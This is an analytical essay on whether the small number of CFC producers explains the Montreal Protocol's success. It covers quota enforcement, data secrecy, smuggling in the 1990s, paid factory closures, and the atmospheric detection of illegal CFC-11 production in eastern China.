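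Other producers' positions also followed their products. DuPont, Atochem and Montedison invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, while ICI put more of its effort into HFCs and told the British government that an early switch to them was feasible. In the early 1990s most European governments wanted to end HCFC use sooner than the United States did, though France sided with the Americans. At Copenhagen in 1992 the American delegation won permission to use HCFCs in the air conditioners of large buildings until 2030. DuPont wanted strict rules for one chemical and lenient rules for another. Its plans for each chemical easily explain this, but the number of producers cannot, because the industry was equally concentrated in both cases.

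### What concentration added to the profit motive

Having few producers still mattered, because DuPont was large enough to break the industry's united front alone. According to Falkner, it did so again in March 1988. Governments and scientists had been treating a complete phase-out as technically doubtful, and now the largest producer said it would carry one out. In Europe, Hoechst's decision similarly helped the German government adopt a target of a 95 per cent cut by 1995 and press the rest of the Community to move faster. Britain and France had been holding back a Community position, and ICI and Atochem were more cautious than Hoechst. By 1990 the Community was asking for a phase-out by 1997, three years earlier than the United States wanted.

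The differences between the companies mattered as much as their size. If DuPont, Hoechst, ICI and Atochem had all faced the same laws and prospects, they might have resisted together for longer. ICI and Atochem had the skill to make substitutes, but in 1986 they still had European aerosol customers, and their governments were not threatening strict rules. DuPont had already lost its aerosol market and expected new American laws. These circumstances are a better explanation for why DuPont moved first than any difference in the number of producers on each side of the Atlantic.

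Concentration also raised expected profits. In a standard economic model, *n* equal companies each choose how much to make, and profit over running costs makes up 1/(*ne*) of the price, where *e* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. For a refrigerant that makes up a tiny part of a refrigerator's cost, *e* might be 0.5. Three sellers could then charge 3 times their running costs, while twenty could charge only about 1.1 times. The real market fit the model less exactly, since customers could often switch to other technologies, but DuPont did expect higher margins because of weaker competition. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, each large producer planned to specialize in certain chemicals, which would limit competition further.

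But having few CFC producers did not guarantee that there would be few sellers of substitutes. The difficulty of making the new chemicals and the terms of the treaty kept smaller companies out. In London in 1990, developing countries wanted access to the technology, and governments promised to help but refused to make licensing compulsory. This protected the large producers' expected profits. It also meant that a country such as India, which had its own small CFC industry, might have to buy substitutes for chemicals it could make itself.

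## Whether few plants made the controls easy to monitor and enforce

The treaty limited production and trade rather than emissions, so regulators did not have to measure leaks from millions of refrigerators and spray cans. In the United States, they needed records from only about fifteen companies. According to Nangle, five made CFCs there in the late 1980s and about ten imported them. Most of the CFCs they sold would eventually reach the air, so production is a good guide to total emissions. It is a poor guide to emissions in a single year because CFCs escape from spray cans at once but can take decades to escape from insulating foam.

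### Why governments regulated producers

In *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies*, a British trade department paper, Ambler (1986) argued that enforcement is generally cheapest in industries with few producers. The industries that used CFCs had more companies and sites than the industry that produced them.

Ambler also described a weakness of banning particular uses. If a government bans CFCs in aerosols, producers may temporarily cut their prices, which would encourage other uses. Those uses may also grow regardless, as foam did in the European Community after 1976. A limit on total production covers every use and raises the price, so the buyers who value CFCs least give them up first, without officials having to identify them.

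The European Community favoured a cap on capacity at the time, so a British official had reason to praise one. But EPA, which wanted much deeper cuts, also chose to regulate producers. Nangle describes the alternatives EPA considered. Under a fee on CFCs, customers might have paid and kept using them. Fees and auctioned permits would both have raised more money than the programme cost, and EPA doubted it had the legal power to do that. Controls on selected user industries could have failed if other uses grew. EPA settled on quotas for producers and importers, which Nangle calls "the most easily enforced option".

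The treaty's definitions also reduce the number of places to check. As EPA (1987) explains, the limits apply only to chemicals in bulk. A CFC inside a refrigerator does not count as an import, so customs officers do not have to examine refrigerators. Negotiators chose 1986 as the base year so that no country could get a higher limit by raising its output during the talks in 1987.

The Community's regulation worked in much the same way. A British minister told Parliament in 1988 that it bound producers and importers directly and left the market to determine how customers used the remaining supply (Hansard).

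### From a company's allowance to a national total

EPA divided the American limit among companies by giving them single-use allowances. To make a kilogram of CFCs, a company needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance. An importer needed only a consumption allowance. An exporter could obtain extra consumption allowances by proving that a shipment had left for another country in the treaty. In effect, these rules applied the treaty's definition of consumption to each company.

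In EPA's example, a producer with 20 kilograms of production allowances and 15 of consumption allowances can make only 15 kilograms. If it exports 5 of them, it gets 5 more consumption allowances and can make another 5 kilograms.

Producers had to keep daily records and report every quarter. EPA estimated in 1992 that this would take each producer 88 hours a quarter, or about nine working weeks a year. Under the 1992 rules, every kilogram a company made beyond its allowances was a separate violation.

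The American figures for 1986 show how company reports became a national total. Besides the four producers, seven importers held consumption allowances in 1992, also based on their activity in 1986. Adding up all the companies' allowances gives the following totals, in which the trade column is the difference between production and consumption:

| United States, 1986, thousand tonnes | Production | Imports minus exports | Consumption | Ozone weight | Weighted consumption |
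|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 91.6 | +0.4 | 92.0 | 1.0 | 92.0 |
| CFC-12 | 147.0 | +1.4 | 148.4 | 1.0 | 148.4 |
| CFC-113 | 80.3 | −9.3 | 71.1 | 0.8 | 56.9 |
| CFC-114 | 5.7 | −0.5 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| CFC-115 | 4.2 | +1.8 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Total | 328.8 | −6.2 | 322.6 | | 306.0 |

(Some figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The unrounded totals are 322,552 tonnes of consumption and 305,963 weighted tonnes. UNEP's 1991 review of the data that governments had sent to the Secretariat gives the same two figures for the United States. The weighted total was the American ceiling when the freeze on CFCs began in July 1989. For the first twelve months of the freeze, the United States reported 231,083 weighted tonnes, 24.5 per cent below the ceiling.

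The match also shows how much the system depended on companies reporting honestly. The Secretariat could check a government's arithmetic and compare the total with the limit, but if a producer had hidden some of its output, the national total would have been wrong by the same amount. A company could get a larger allowance by exaggerating its 1986 output, and once the limits applied, it gained by reporting less than it made.

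False reporting was probably riskier for companies in a small industry, because officials could compare a few companies' figures with their purchases of raw materials such as carbon tetrachloride. The EPA's 1992 rules also required records from companies that used carbon tetrachloride as feedstock.

National laws set the penalties for companies. At the international level, a committee of five countries reviewed the reports, tried to settle problems amicably and made recommendations to the full meeting of the parties.

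### How complete the first reports were

By May 1991 the Secretariat had sent out six requests for 1986 data. UNEP's review lists how the 71 parties (70 countries and the European Community) had answered:

| Report for 1986 | Parties |
|---|---|
| Complete, or enough to meet the requirement | 32 |
| Incomplete | 18 |
| Included in the Soviet Union's report | 2 |
| No data available | 6 |
| No response | 13 |

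Fewer than half of the parties had met the treaty's reporting requirements. Yet government reports, including some from countries outside the treaty, covered about 94 per cent of estimated world consumption, and UNEP estimated most of the rest. The gaps mattered little because most of the countries that did not report used few CFCs. Among the parties that did not respond, UNEP's largest estimates were 10,000 tonnes for Poland and 4,400 for Iran, out of a world total of about 1,172,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons.

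Production was even easier to count. Thirteen parties, counting the Community as one, accounted for 99.5 per cent of the production that governments reported. West Germany, Italy and Greece made controlled chemicals but sent no national figures, though the Community's total covered them.

Relying on a few large reports means that one bad report can cause a larger error than many missing ones. The Soviet Union reported figures for the wrong year, and it accounted for almost 11 per cent of estimated world consumption. That was about nine times the amount UNEP had to estimate for all the parties without usable reports.

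Trade data were much weaker. The parties reported exporting about 180,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 but importing only 97,000. Sales to countries outside the treaty could explain most of the difference, since those countries used about 83,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons. But the parties did not have to separate exports to members from exports to non-members in their 1986 reports, so the Secretariat could not confirm this.

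Experts who met in Nairobi in December 1990 explained that trade was hard to track partly because international customs codes did not distinguish one controlled chemical from another. Traders also sold CFCs under many brand names and in mixtures, and customs officers often lacked the training to recognize them. South Africa, itself a producer, could not identify which chemicals it had imported because they all shared one customs category. The world customs body recommended new codes in 1990 but could not formally amend the system until 1996.

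Reports on actual compliance came in slowly too. Of the 48 parties that owed data for 1989, only 23 had sent any by May 1991. The early results were still encouraging. All eleven developed parties with complete CFC data for 1986 and 1989 had reduced their consumption, by 6 to 52 per cent. Thailand's had doubled and Malaysia's had risen by 57 per cent, but the Secretariat was treating both as Article 5 countries, which did not yet have to make cuts.

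### Why Britain kept its figures secret

When British ministers gave only European totals in 1988, they were continuing a policy whose stated reason was the small number of producers. In March 1987 the MP Ron Davies asked why the government considered market shares confidential. The trade minister, Giles Shaw, replied that Britain had only two CFC producers, and that each could calculate the other's share if the British share of the European market became public (Hansard (1987)).

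With a third producer, each company could have worked out only its two rivals' combined output.

Both British producers had to report their figures to the European Commission every six months, in confidence, and they sent copies to two British government departments (Hansard (1990)). In May 1992 a minister said that British consumption had halved between 1986 and 1989, a faster fall than any other developed country claimed. The minister also said that production figures remained confidential and that nobody broke down the Community's consumption by country (Hansard (1992)), so MPs had to take the comparison on trust.

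Regulators could choose whether to keep production figures secret, even with so few producers. In the United States, only two companies made CFC-113 and only DuPont made CFC-115, yet EPA published each company's 1986 output of both chemicals. Those figures were six years old by the time of the 1992 rule, which may have made them less useful to competitors.

In 1990 the treaty's members compromised by agreeing to make consumption data public, while the Secretariat kept production, import and export data in a safe and protected its database with a password. At the Nairobi meeting, some experts said companies had given their governments production figures only on condition of secrecy. Another said producers in his country wanted to publish their figures to show how much they were cutting voluntarily. The group suggested that an accounting firm could combine companies' export figures and release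 only the totals, much as the industry's own survey had done before the treaty.

Secrecy therefore hindered public scrutiny more than official control. The Community could meet its consumption limit jointly, but each member country had its own production limit. Nobody outside the governments, the Commission and the Secretariat could check whether Britain was meeting its production limit.

### The black market of the 1990s

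Company allowances could not control CFCs that bypassed the companies on EPA's list. As legal supplies became scarce and expensive in the 1990s, smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Western Europe. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs then in use may have come from the black market. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in value among smuggled goods.

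Nobody knew the true amount of smuggled CFCs. Companies that sold CFCs legally were losing business to smugglers, so they had a reason to exaggerate the problem. But Jerry Mahlman, a scientist at NOAA, said that even a cheating rate of 10 per cent could keep CFC levels in the stratosphere from falling.

American tax policy made smuggling more profitable. The base tax on CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 by 1995, and was multiplied by a factor for how much each chemical depletes ozone. The 1995 tax on a 30-pound cylinder of CFC-12 was about $160. DeSombre reports that the tax had tripled the price of many ozone-depleting substances by the mid-1990s, and that legal CFCs cost at least ten times as much as illegal ones. If both figures are right, the tax explains only part of the price gap, and cheap foreign supplies and the scarcity of legal CFCs must explain the rest.

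Most of the demand came from car air conditioners. About 90 per cent of American cars had one, and converting it to use a substitute cost between $200 and $800. A garage that used smuggled CFCs could charge less than the price of a legal refill and still make up to $2,000 per canister.

Smugglers had several ways to get CFCs past customs. Some declared that a shipment was passing through the United States to another country, which exempted it from the tax, and then never sent it on. Others labelled new CFCs as recycled CFCs, which were still legal to use, and inspectors struggled to tell the two apart. Smugglers also carried CFCs over the border from Mexico, where they were cheap to make, and from Canada, where taxes were lower.

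Newly made CFCs were not necessarily illegal, even after developed countries had phased them out. Those countries could still produce up to 15 per cent of their 1986 level for developing countries, which allowed the United States nearly 50,000 tonnes a year. Developing countries could also continue making CFCs for themselves. Russia had extra time to stop production, and many people suspected that much of the smuggled supply came from there.

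A comparison with halons suggests that the black market in CFCs had more to do with price and demand than with the number of producers. Only three companies held American production allowances for halons, so halon production was about as concentrated as CFC production. Yet according to DeSombre, the black market in halons was small and mostly outside the United States. Congress had exempted halons from the tax in 1990 and then capped the tax on them at 25 cents a pound for three years, and recycled halon was plentiful.

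EPA tried to close the gaps at the border. In May 1995 it changed its rules on goods in transit. *Air programs*, an EPA rule of August 1998, required shipments of used CFCs to carry a letter through customs showing that the agency did not object to the import. Legal sellers also called EPA's tip lines to report suspected smugglers. Having few legal suppliers may have helped here, since each lost more to smuggling than it would have in a crowded market.

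Writing in 2000, DeSombre expected the black market to fade for several reasons:

- Large users of CFCs mostly avoided smuggled supplies, which were often impure and could damage expensive equipment or get the buyer into trouble with the tax authorities.
- New cars no longer used CFCs, and car air conditioners wear out faster than industrial cooling systems.
- The cost of converting old air conditioners was falling.
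- From 2000, a new licensing system for imports and exports would make it easier to tell legal trade from illegal trade.

DeSombre also thought that the tax had done more good than harm, because it persuaded so many legal users to switch early.

The conditions that supported this trade largely disappeared. Old cars went to the scrapyard, Russia closed its factories in 2000, and developing countries reached their general phase-out date in 2010. This is indirect evidence that CFC smuggling into rich countries declined, though it does not show how quickly.

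### Paying Russia's factories to close

Donors could solve the problem of Russia's CFC industry by dealing with a few companies. In October 1998, ten donor countries promised $19 million to help close Russia's CFC and halon factories, according to *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*, a report by the environmental news service edie. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund, was to add about $10 million.

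Only seven companies had to agree to end production in Russia. edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* puts their compensation at $17.3 million. The rest of the money paid for technical help and for Russian and international experts to monitor the closures. The Russian government banned production from 20 December 2000. One of the seven companies, the Redkino Pilot Plant, made CFC-13, a minor product. A World Bank document shows that the bank and a consulting firm inspected the plant in July 1999 and that companies received compensation for carrying out an agreed closure plan.

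The head of UNEP, Klaus Toepfer, said the closures would remove half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, but most of that capacity was idle. edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* gives the seven companies' potential output as about 140,000 tonnes a year. Their actual output had fallen from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998, according to the World Bank, so by then they were using less than 9 per cent of their capacity.

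The cost per kilogram depends on whether one uses the factories' potential or actual output. GEF put it at $0.20, which matches the whole package of about $28 million divided by potential output. Dividing by actual output in 1998 gives about $2.30. That was still a reasonable price, since a single payment ended production for good and prevented the idle plants from restarting.

By 1998 Russia's recorded output exceeded its consumption by only about 2,000 tonnes. Unless a lot of production went unrecorded, most of the Russian CFCs on the black market must have left the country earlier. The closures came too late to stop the worst of the smuggling, but they removed a source that customs officers had struggled to control at the border.

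GEF set aside up to $60 million to help Russian users switch to substitutes, about twice the cost of closing the factories, although Russia was using less than 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year by 1998. Donors could find seven producers, agree on a price and check that each plant had stopped, but users were spread across many industries, and each needed new equipment or a new process. If donors had closed the factories without helping the users, some users would have had a reason to look for smuggled CFCs.

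Having few producers made it easy to count output and close factories, but did little to help customs officers or to reduce demand from millions of car owners. It also helped only with factories that officials knew about, since an unregistered plant has no allowance and files no reports. When some factories made CFC-11 illegally in the 2010s, scientists detected it by measuring the atmosphere.

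## What happened as production moved to other countries

If the Montreal Protocol's success depended on having few producers, CFCs should have become harder to control once developing countries became the main source, which they did within ten years of the treaty. In 1996 developed countries made about 34,000 tonnes of CFCs, for essential uses and for customers in developing countries. Developing countries covered by Article 5 of the treaty were making about three times as much, an average of 108,000 tonnes a year from 1995 to 1997. These figures come from TEAP (2019), a study by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which advises the treaty's members on technical questions.

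Production had spread to new countries, but the 108,000 tonnes were only about a tenth of what the world had made in 1986.

### Factories in China and India

China had many CFC factories, most of them small by Western standards. TEAP lists fourteen that were to be dismantled under a 1999 plan, with a combined capacity of about 22,600 tonnes a year. The largest could make 5,000 tonnes and the three smallest 500 each. Their average capacity was about 1,600 tonnes, compared with about 38,000 for the eleven plants that Kendall and colleagues counted in Western Europe in 1978. China's total output before the phase-out was about 47,000 weighted tonnes a year, so these fourteen plants probably made up about half of the industry.

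India's industry was more concentrated. Down To Earth's *Fig leaf for the business world* names four main producers: SRF, Gujarat Fluorochemicals, Chemplast Sanmar and Navin Fluorine. Together with some smaller companies, they made about 20,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, sold 6,700 tonnes in India and exported the rest. Their output was about fifteen times India's total in 1981.

### Paying for closure

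The Multilateral Fund paid to end CFC production in seven countries. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, explains that the Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. The dates below are from TEAP, except for India's first agreement:

| Country | First agreement | Agreed end of CFC production | Size of industry before closure, tonnes |
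|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1999 | 2010 | 25,300 allowed in 2004 |
| India | 1999 | 2009 | about 20,000 a year |
| Argentina | 2002 | 2008 | 3,015 made in 2002 |
| North Korea | 2002 | 2003 | no figure |
| Mexico | 2003 | 2006 | up to 22,000 over 2003–05 |
| Venezuela | 2004 | 2007 | 4,400 allowed in 2004 |
| Romania | 2005 | 2005 | capacity of 4,750 |

India asked for $250 million to close its CFC production, and the World Bank estimated that $179 million would be enough. After four years of debate, the Fund agreed to pay $82 million over ten years, according to Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000). That is about $4 per kilogram of yearly output. China's 1999 agreement is usually put at $150 million, or about $3 per kilogram. With India's agreement, 71 per cent of CFC production in developing and former communist countries was due to close, according to edie's *India gets $82 million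 to help get rid of CFCs*.

The Fund paid in yearly instalments and could withhold money if a country missed its target. Inspectors compared each factory's daily production records with its raw material purchases, sales and accounts, and checked its exports against customs records. When a plant closed, they wanted photographs or video showing that workers had dismantled the main equipment.

According to reported figures, this worked very well. CFC-11 production in Article 5 countries fell from 46,000 tonnes in 1997 to 360 tonnes in 2010, all of it for essential uses. China closed its CFC and halon capacity nearly three years early, according to the World Bank (2013). The Fund later also had to pay to close factories making HCFCs, which were replacements for CFCs. In 2013 it promised China up to $380 million to end HCFC production by 2030 and close idle capacity (UNEP, 2013).

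Payments partly made up for the larger number of producers. The Fund made agreements with seven governments, each of which took responsibility for its own producers, so it did not have to bargain with every factory owner. But the owner of a factory that the government did not know about received no compensation for closing, and could sell to customers whose legal suppliers had closed.

Before 2004, China's environment agency found and closed a number of illegal CFC plants, each able to make 100 to 200 tonnes a year. TEAP reports that legal producers had usually informed on these plants after noticing disturbances in the market. Once the legal producers had closed, they had no sales to protect, so officials probably lost their best informants.

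### How scientists noticed new emissions

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen after 2012, when they should have been falling. They worked this out from how quickly the gas was disappearing from the air.

Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys a nearly fixed fraction of the world's CFC-11 each year. If the total falls more slowly than that, new emissions must be making up the difference:

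emissions = A₂ − A₁ × e^(−1/T)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the amounts in the air at the start and end of a year, and T is the average lifetime of the gas in years. Montzka's team used a lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 1.7 per cent of the gas disappears each year.

Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of a CFC and natural processes destroy about 86,000 tonnes of it a year. If the total falls by 40,000 tonnes (0.8 per cent) in a year, emissions must have been about 46,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 25,000 tonnes (0.5 per cent), emissions must have been about 61,000 tonnes, which is 15,000 tonnes more.

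The true lifetime is uncertain, but this affects the estimated level of emissions more than the estimated increase. With a lifetime of 52 years, the two results in the example would be about 55,000 and 70,000 tonnes, still 15,000 apart.

The real decline in CFC-11 levels slowed by about as much as in the example. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, put it at 0.8 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012 and 0.5 per cent from 2014 to 2018. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions averaged 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, which was 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, above the 2002–12 average. The difference in CFC-11 levels between the hemispheres also widened, which suggests that most of the new emissions came from the northern hemisphere.

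TEAP's experts concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again and using it in new foam. Old insulating foam in buildings, refrigerators and landfills still held roughly 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, which demolition can release. But for old foam to explain the whole increase in CFC-11 emissions, the share escaping each year would have had to jump by almost a percentage point in about two years. TEAP tried a wide range of assumptions about leaks and past production, and none reproduced the increase.

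### Tracing the emissions to eastern China

To find where a gas comes from, scientists need a station close enough to catch plumes of polluted air before they mix with the rest of the atmosphere, because global averages cannot show the source. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used readings from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island.

They combined the readings with computer models that use weather records to work out where each parcel of air had been. In a simplified case with two regions, A and B, suppose that Monday's air is three times as sensitive to emissions from A as to those from B, and the station measures 7 units of CFC-11 above the background. Tuesday's air is twice as sensitive to B as to A, and the reading is 4 units:

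3a + b = 7

a + 2b = 4

The solution is a = 2 and b = 1, so region A emits twice as much as region B. The real calculation used thousands of readings and many small areas, and allowed for errors in both the measurements and the weather models.

Rigby's team found that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. Most of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The team concluded that eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, and found no significant increase in any other region with adequate monitoring. Chipperfield and colleagues later estimated the share at 60 (±40) per cent. The evidence that eastern China was a large source is strong, but its share of the global increase is very uncertain.

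### Who made the CFC-11

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese companies that made insulating foam or its ingredients, and eighteen of them reported using CFC-11 illegally. This supported the idea that the gas was going into foam, but the sample included only companies willing to talk, so it could not show how much the whole industry used.

Foam makers had a reason to go back to CFC-11. Many had replaced it with HCFC-141b, but the treaty's limits on HCFCs began in 2013 and made that chemical scarcer and more expensive. Switching back required only small changes to the recipe. TEAP saw CFC-11 offered at $2,200 a tonne. At that price, a workshop making 2,000 tonnes a year would take in $4.4 million.

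Illegal production was much larger than the extra emissions, because closed-cell foam traps most of the gas. For every 1,000 tonnes that escape while a factory makes the foam, at least 3,000 stay inside it. TEAP estimated that producers made 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year from 2012. That is about as much as, or more than, all Article 5 countries together reported at their peak in 1997.

The panel considered 22 ways to make CFC-11 and thought two were most likely. One was a micro-plant, a simple workshop that fills its reactor from cylinders and drums and makes CFC-11 good enough for foam. Its owner could rent the premises and would need little equipment. The other was an existing factory for HCFC-22 or HFC-32, two legal refrigerants. Operators can switch such a plant to CFC-11 in about a week. Dividing the missing output by TEAP's figures for each kind of plant shows how little the total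 reveals about the number of producers:

| Kind of plant | Output of one plant, tonnes a year | Plants needed for 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-plant | 100–2,000 | 20 to 700 |
| Small new or rebuilt plant | 6,000–10,000 | 4 to 12 |
| Large HCFC-22 or HFC-32 plant | 30,000–50,000 | 1 to 3 |

TEAP doubted that micro-plants could have made all of it. After governments sent more information, the panel also judged the HCFC-22 route unlikely, because inspectors already monitored HCFC-22 factories. It kept the route on its list only because the method was technically so easy.

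The supply of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material, was a better clue. Making this much CFC-11 would take 45,000 to 120,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, depending on how much CFC-12 was made at the same time. Factories that make two common solvents unavoidably produce carbon tetrachloride as a by-product. Several regions had enough to spare for a small CFC-11 operation, but only China had enough for a large one. Even if hundreds of workshops were making CFC-11, they would have depended for carbon tetrachloride on a smaller number of large chemical plants, which officials could monitor.

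### China's response and the fall in emissions

China was already prosecuting illegal producers before the scandal. The government told TEAP that between 2010 and mid-2018 it had dealt with 24 cases of illegal production of ozone-depleting substances, 14 of them involving CFC-11, and destroyed about 84 tonnes of CFC-11. After Montzka's paper, officials inspected companies across the country, demolished two CFC-11 factories, in Liaoning and Henan, and seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11. *China phases out 280,000 metric tons of ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) quotes a vice-minister promising further inspections. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11*, China also introduced laboratory methods for detecting the gas in finished products.

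The seizures totalled about 114 tonnes, less than 0.3 per cent of what producers must have made in a single year. Either officials found very few of the factories, or most had already stopped production or got rid of their stock.

China also sent the panel figures on the chemicals its foam makers used. Use of HCFC-141b fell from about 63,600 tonnes in 2011 to 36,400 in 2017, while foam output rose by 28 per cent. In the figures, legal alternatives such as cyclopentane make up the difference. This is weak evidence that nobody used CFC-11. Applying China's own mixing ratios to the listed chemicals gives between 45 and 47 per cent of the stated foam output in every year. This steady share suggests that officials calculated foam output from the chemicals on the list. If so, foam made with CFC-11 would not appear in the figures.

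Emissions still fell fast. At the treaty meeting in November 2019, scientists presented early data that showed a decline both globally and in eastern China (UNEP Ozone Secretariat). The full results came out in 2021:

| CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | Change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2002–12 to 2014–16 | +13,000 | ±5,000 |
| Eastern China, 2008–12 to 2014–17 | +7,000 | ±4,000 |
| World, 2018 to 2019 | −18,000 | ±6,000 |
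| Eastern China, 2014–17 to 2019 | −10,000 | ±3,000 |

Some of the fall may have started before the publicity and China's inspections. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, a common by-product of making CFC-11, dropped suddenly in about 2016. Its emissions of carbon tetrachloride fell in about 2017, also before Montzka's paper. Some producers may have stopped because of earlier inspections or for commercial reasons, although the steep global fall in 2019 fits well with a crackdown.

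The damage to the ozone layer was small because the extra emissions did not last. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that these emissions will delay recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years for the Antarctic ozone hole. But the new foam will keep leaking CFC-11 for decades. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the foam may have added about 300,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 in existing products and landfills, an increase of 20 per cent.

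### Leaks from permitted production

Since the CFC-11 case, attention has moved towards factories that may be following the rules. Reimann and colleagues found that far more feedstock escapes than earlier projections assumed.

The Montreal Protocol's members have banned carbon tetrachloride for most uses but allow it as feedstock. TEAP puts global emissions at about 50,000 tonnes a year, and they did not fall significantly between 2010 and 2019. TEAP estimates that leakage ranges from 0.3 per cent of the carbon tetrachloride used in large modern processes to 4.8 per cent for making one pesticide ingredient, so a few badly run factories can emit more than many well-run ones.

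CFCs can also escape during the legal production of other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, published in December 2024, compared models of HFC manufacture with atmospheric measurements. It found signs that factories were making more CFCs, as by-products and as feedstock, than governments had reported. The trade publication Cooling Post reports that the treaty's scientific advisers attribute a group of unexplained CFC emissions to feedstocks, by-products or unknown sources.

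Knowing which factories emit a gas does not ensure accurate reporting, as shown by HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that does not harm ozone. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22 and comes mainly from factories that governments already know about. China had 32 HCFC-22 production lines in 2017 and India had six, and together the two countries made about three quarters of the world's supply. Based on what governments had reported, the world should have emitted 2,200 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2019. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Chemical Nightmare Spreads*, actual emissions were about 17,200 tonnes.

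The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) calculates that between 2014 and 2024 Article 5 countries reported making 19,976 weighted tonnes more HCFCs than they consumed, enough to supply them for 1.7 years at the 2025 limit. Unsold stock cannot explain the gap, because the treaty counts it as consumption. Legal exports to developed countries could explain some of it, and the rest would have to be reporting errors or illegal trade. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* shows that emissions of this chemical, used to make foam, also rose during its phase-out, though old foam may be partly responsible.

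China has tightened its rules on sales of controlled chemicals. Its plan for 2025 to 2030 requires every seller to register and online marketplaces to block unauthorized listings (Climate Cooperation China summarizes the plan). These rules target the small dealers that a quota system for large producers would miss.

Monitoring has also improved, but coverage is still uneven. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used two new sites in Zhejiang province, which detect emissions from that part of China better than Gosan does. Inland regions have poorer coverage. *Pollution Characteristics and Assessment of Carcinogenic and Non-Carcinogenic Risks*, a 2026 study of a city in Sichuan, found methyl bromide at more than three times the global background level. The gas could come from biomass burning and rapeseed fields as well as industry, and much of China's methyl bromide emissions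 remain unexplained.

### Whether the controls failed or the monitoring worked

Nobody has established who made most of the CFC-11, so the case may not confirm, as it seems to, that many small producers are harder to control than a few large ones. If a few refrigerant factories made most of the gas, inspectors missed a huge violation at the kind of plant they were supposed to be watching, and a larger number of producers was not the problem.

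Illegal CFC production suggests that paying producers to close their plants has limits. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat dates the start of undisclosed production to about 2007, the year China officially closed its CFC plants. Nobody has shown that the first illegal producers were Chinese, and the timing may be a coincidence. Still, the payments ended the legal supply while foam makers still wanted a cheap blowing agent.

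Others see the case as a success, because scientists found the problem without relying on any producer's honesty. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* calls the quick detection "an important scientific success". Detection took five years if counted from 2013, when emissions began to rise, to the announcement in 2018, but eleven if production began in 2007. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat estimates that producers secretly made 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes by the end of 2019, roughly one to two years' output at the 1980s peak.

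Measuring the air can reveal only large violations. Suppose illegal producers make 10,000 tonnes a year for foam. If 15 per cent leaks from badly run plants and a quarter of the rest escapes during foam making, about 3,600 tonnes reach the air at first. That is less than the 5,000-tonne margin of error in Montzka's estimate. This may be why nobody noticed the secret production between 2007 and 2012, when it was probably 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* identifies uncertainty about how fast old equipment leaks and how long CFCs survive in the air as further obstacles to detection.

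Atmospheric monitoring also depended on government cooperation. Scientists could trace CFC-11 emissions to Shandong and Hebei but not to particular companies, and only Chinese officials could search factories there. China had good reasons to act, including its reputation and the payments it was still receiving from the Multilateral Fund. If the emissions had come from a dozen countries, or from one whose government could not control its companies, the same measurements might have been much less effective.

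On balance, the monitoring worked well enough to stop a large violation, but not to deter it or catch it early. It also depended on luck, because Gosan happened to be downwind of the factories. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat says stations are few and unevenly spread, and is working with scientists to find the gaps. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2021) welcomed the fall in emissions but noted that governments had not finished discussing a "comprehensive fitness check" of the Protocol. On the central estimate, about 40 per cent of the increase in CFC-11 came from outside eastern China, and nobody has found out where.

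## Tests of whether few producers were necessary

Having few producers was necessary for the Montreal Protocol's success if the treaty would have failed without it, and sufficient if it guaranteed success. History cannot be rerun with more CFC producers, so the only available tests are other industries and other chemicals. Having few producers is not necessary if many companies quickly gave up a harmful chemical, and not sufficient if governments struggled to end one that only a few companies made. Most writers who credit concentration claim only that it improved the odds, which one counterexample cannot refute. The illegal CFC-11 of the 2010s is a poor test because nobody knows whether a few factories or hundreds of workshops made it.

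### Aerosols, electronics and refrigeration

Far more companies used CFCs than made them, and some user industries gave them up much faster than others. Falkner compares three of these industries and finds that the treaty's design explains little of the difference, since its rules were the same for CFCs in spray cans and in refrigerators.

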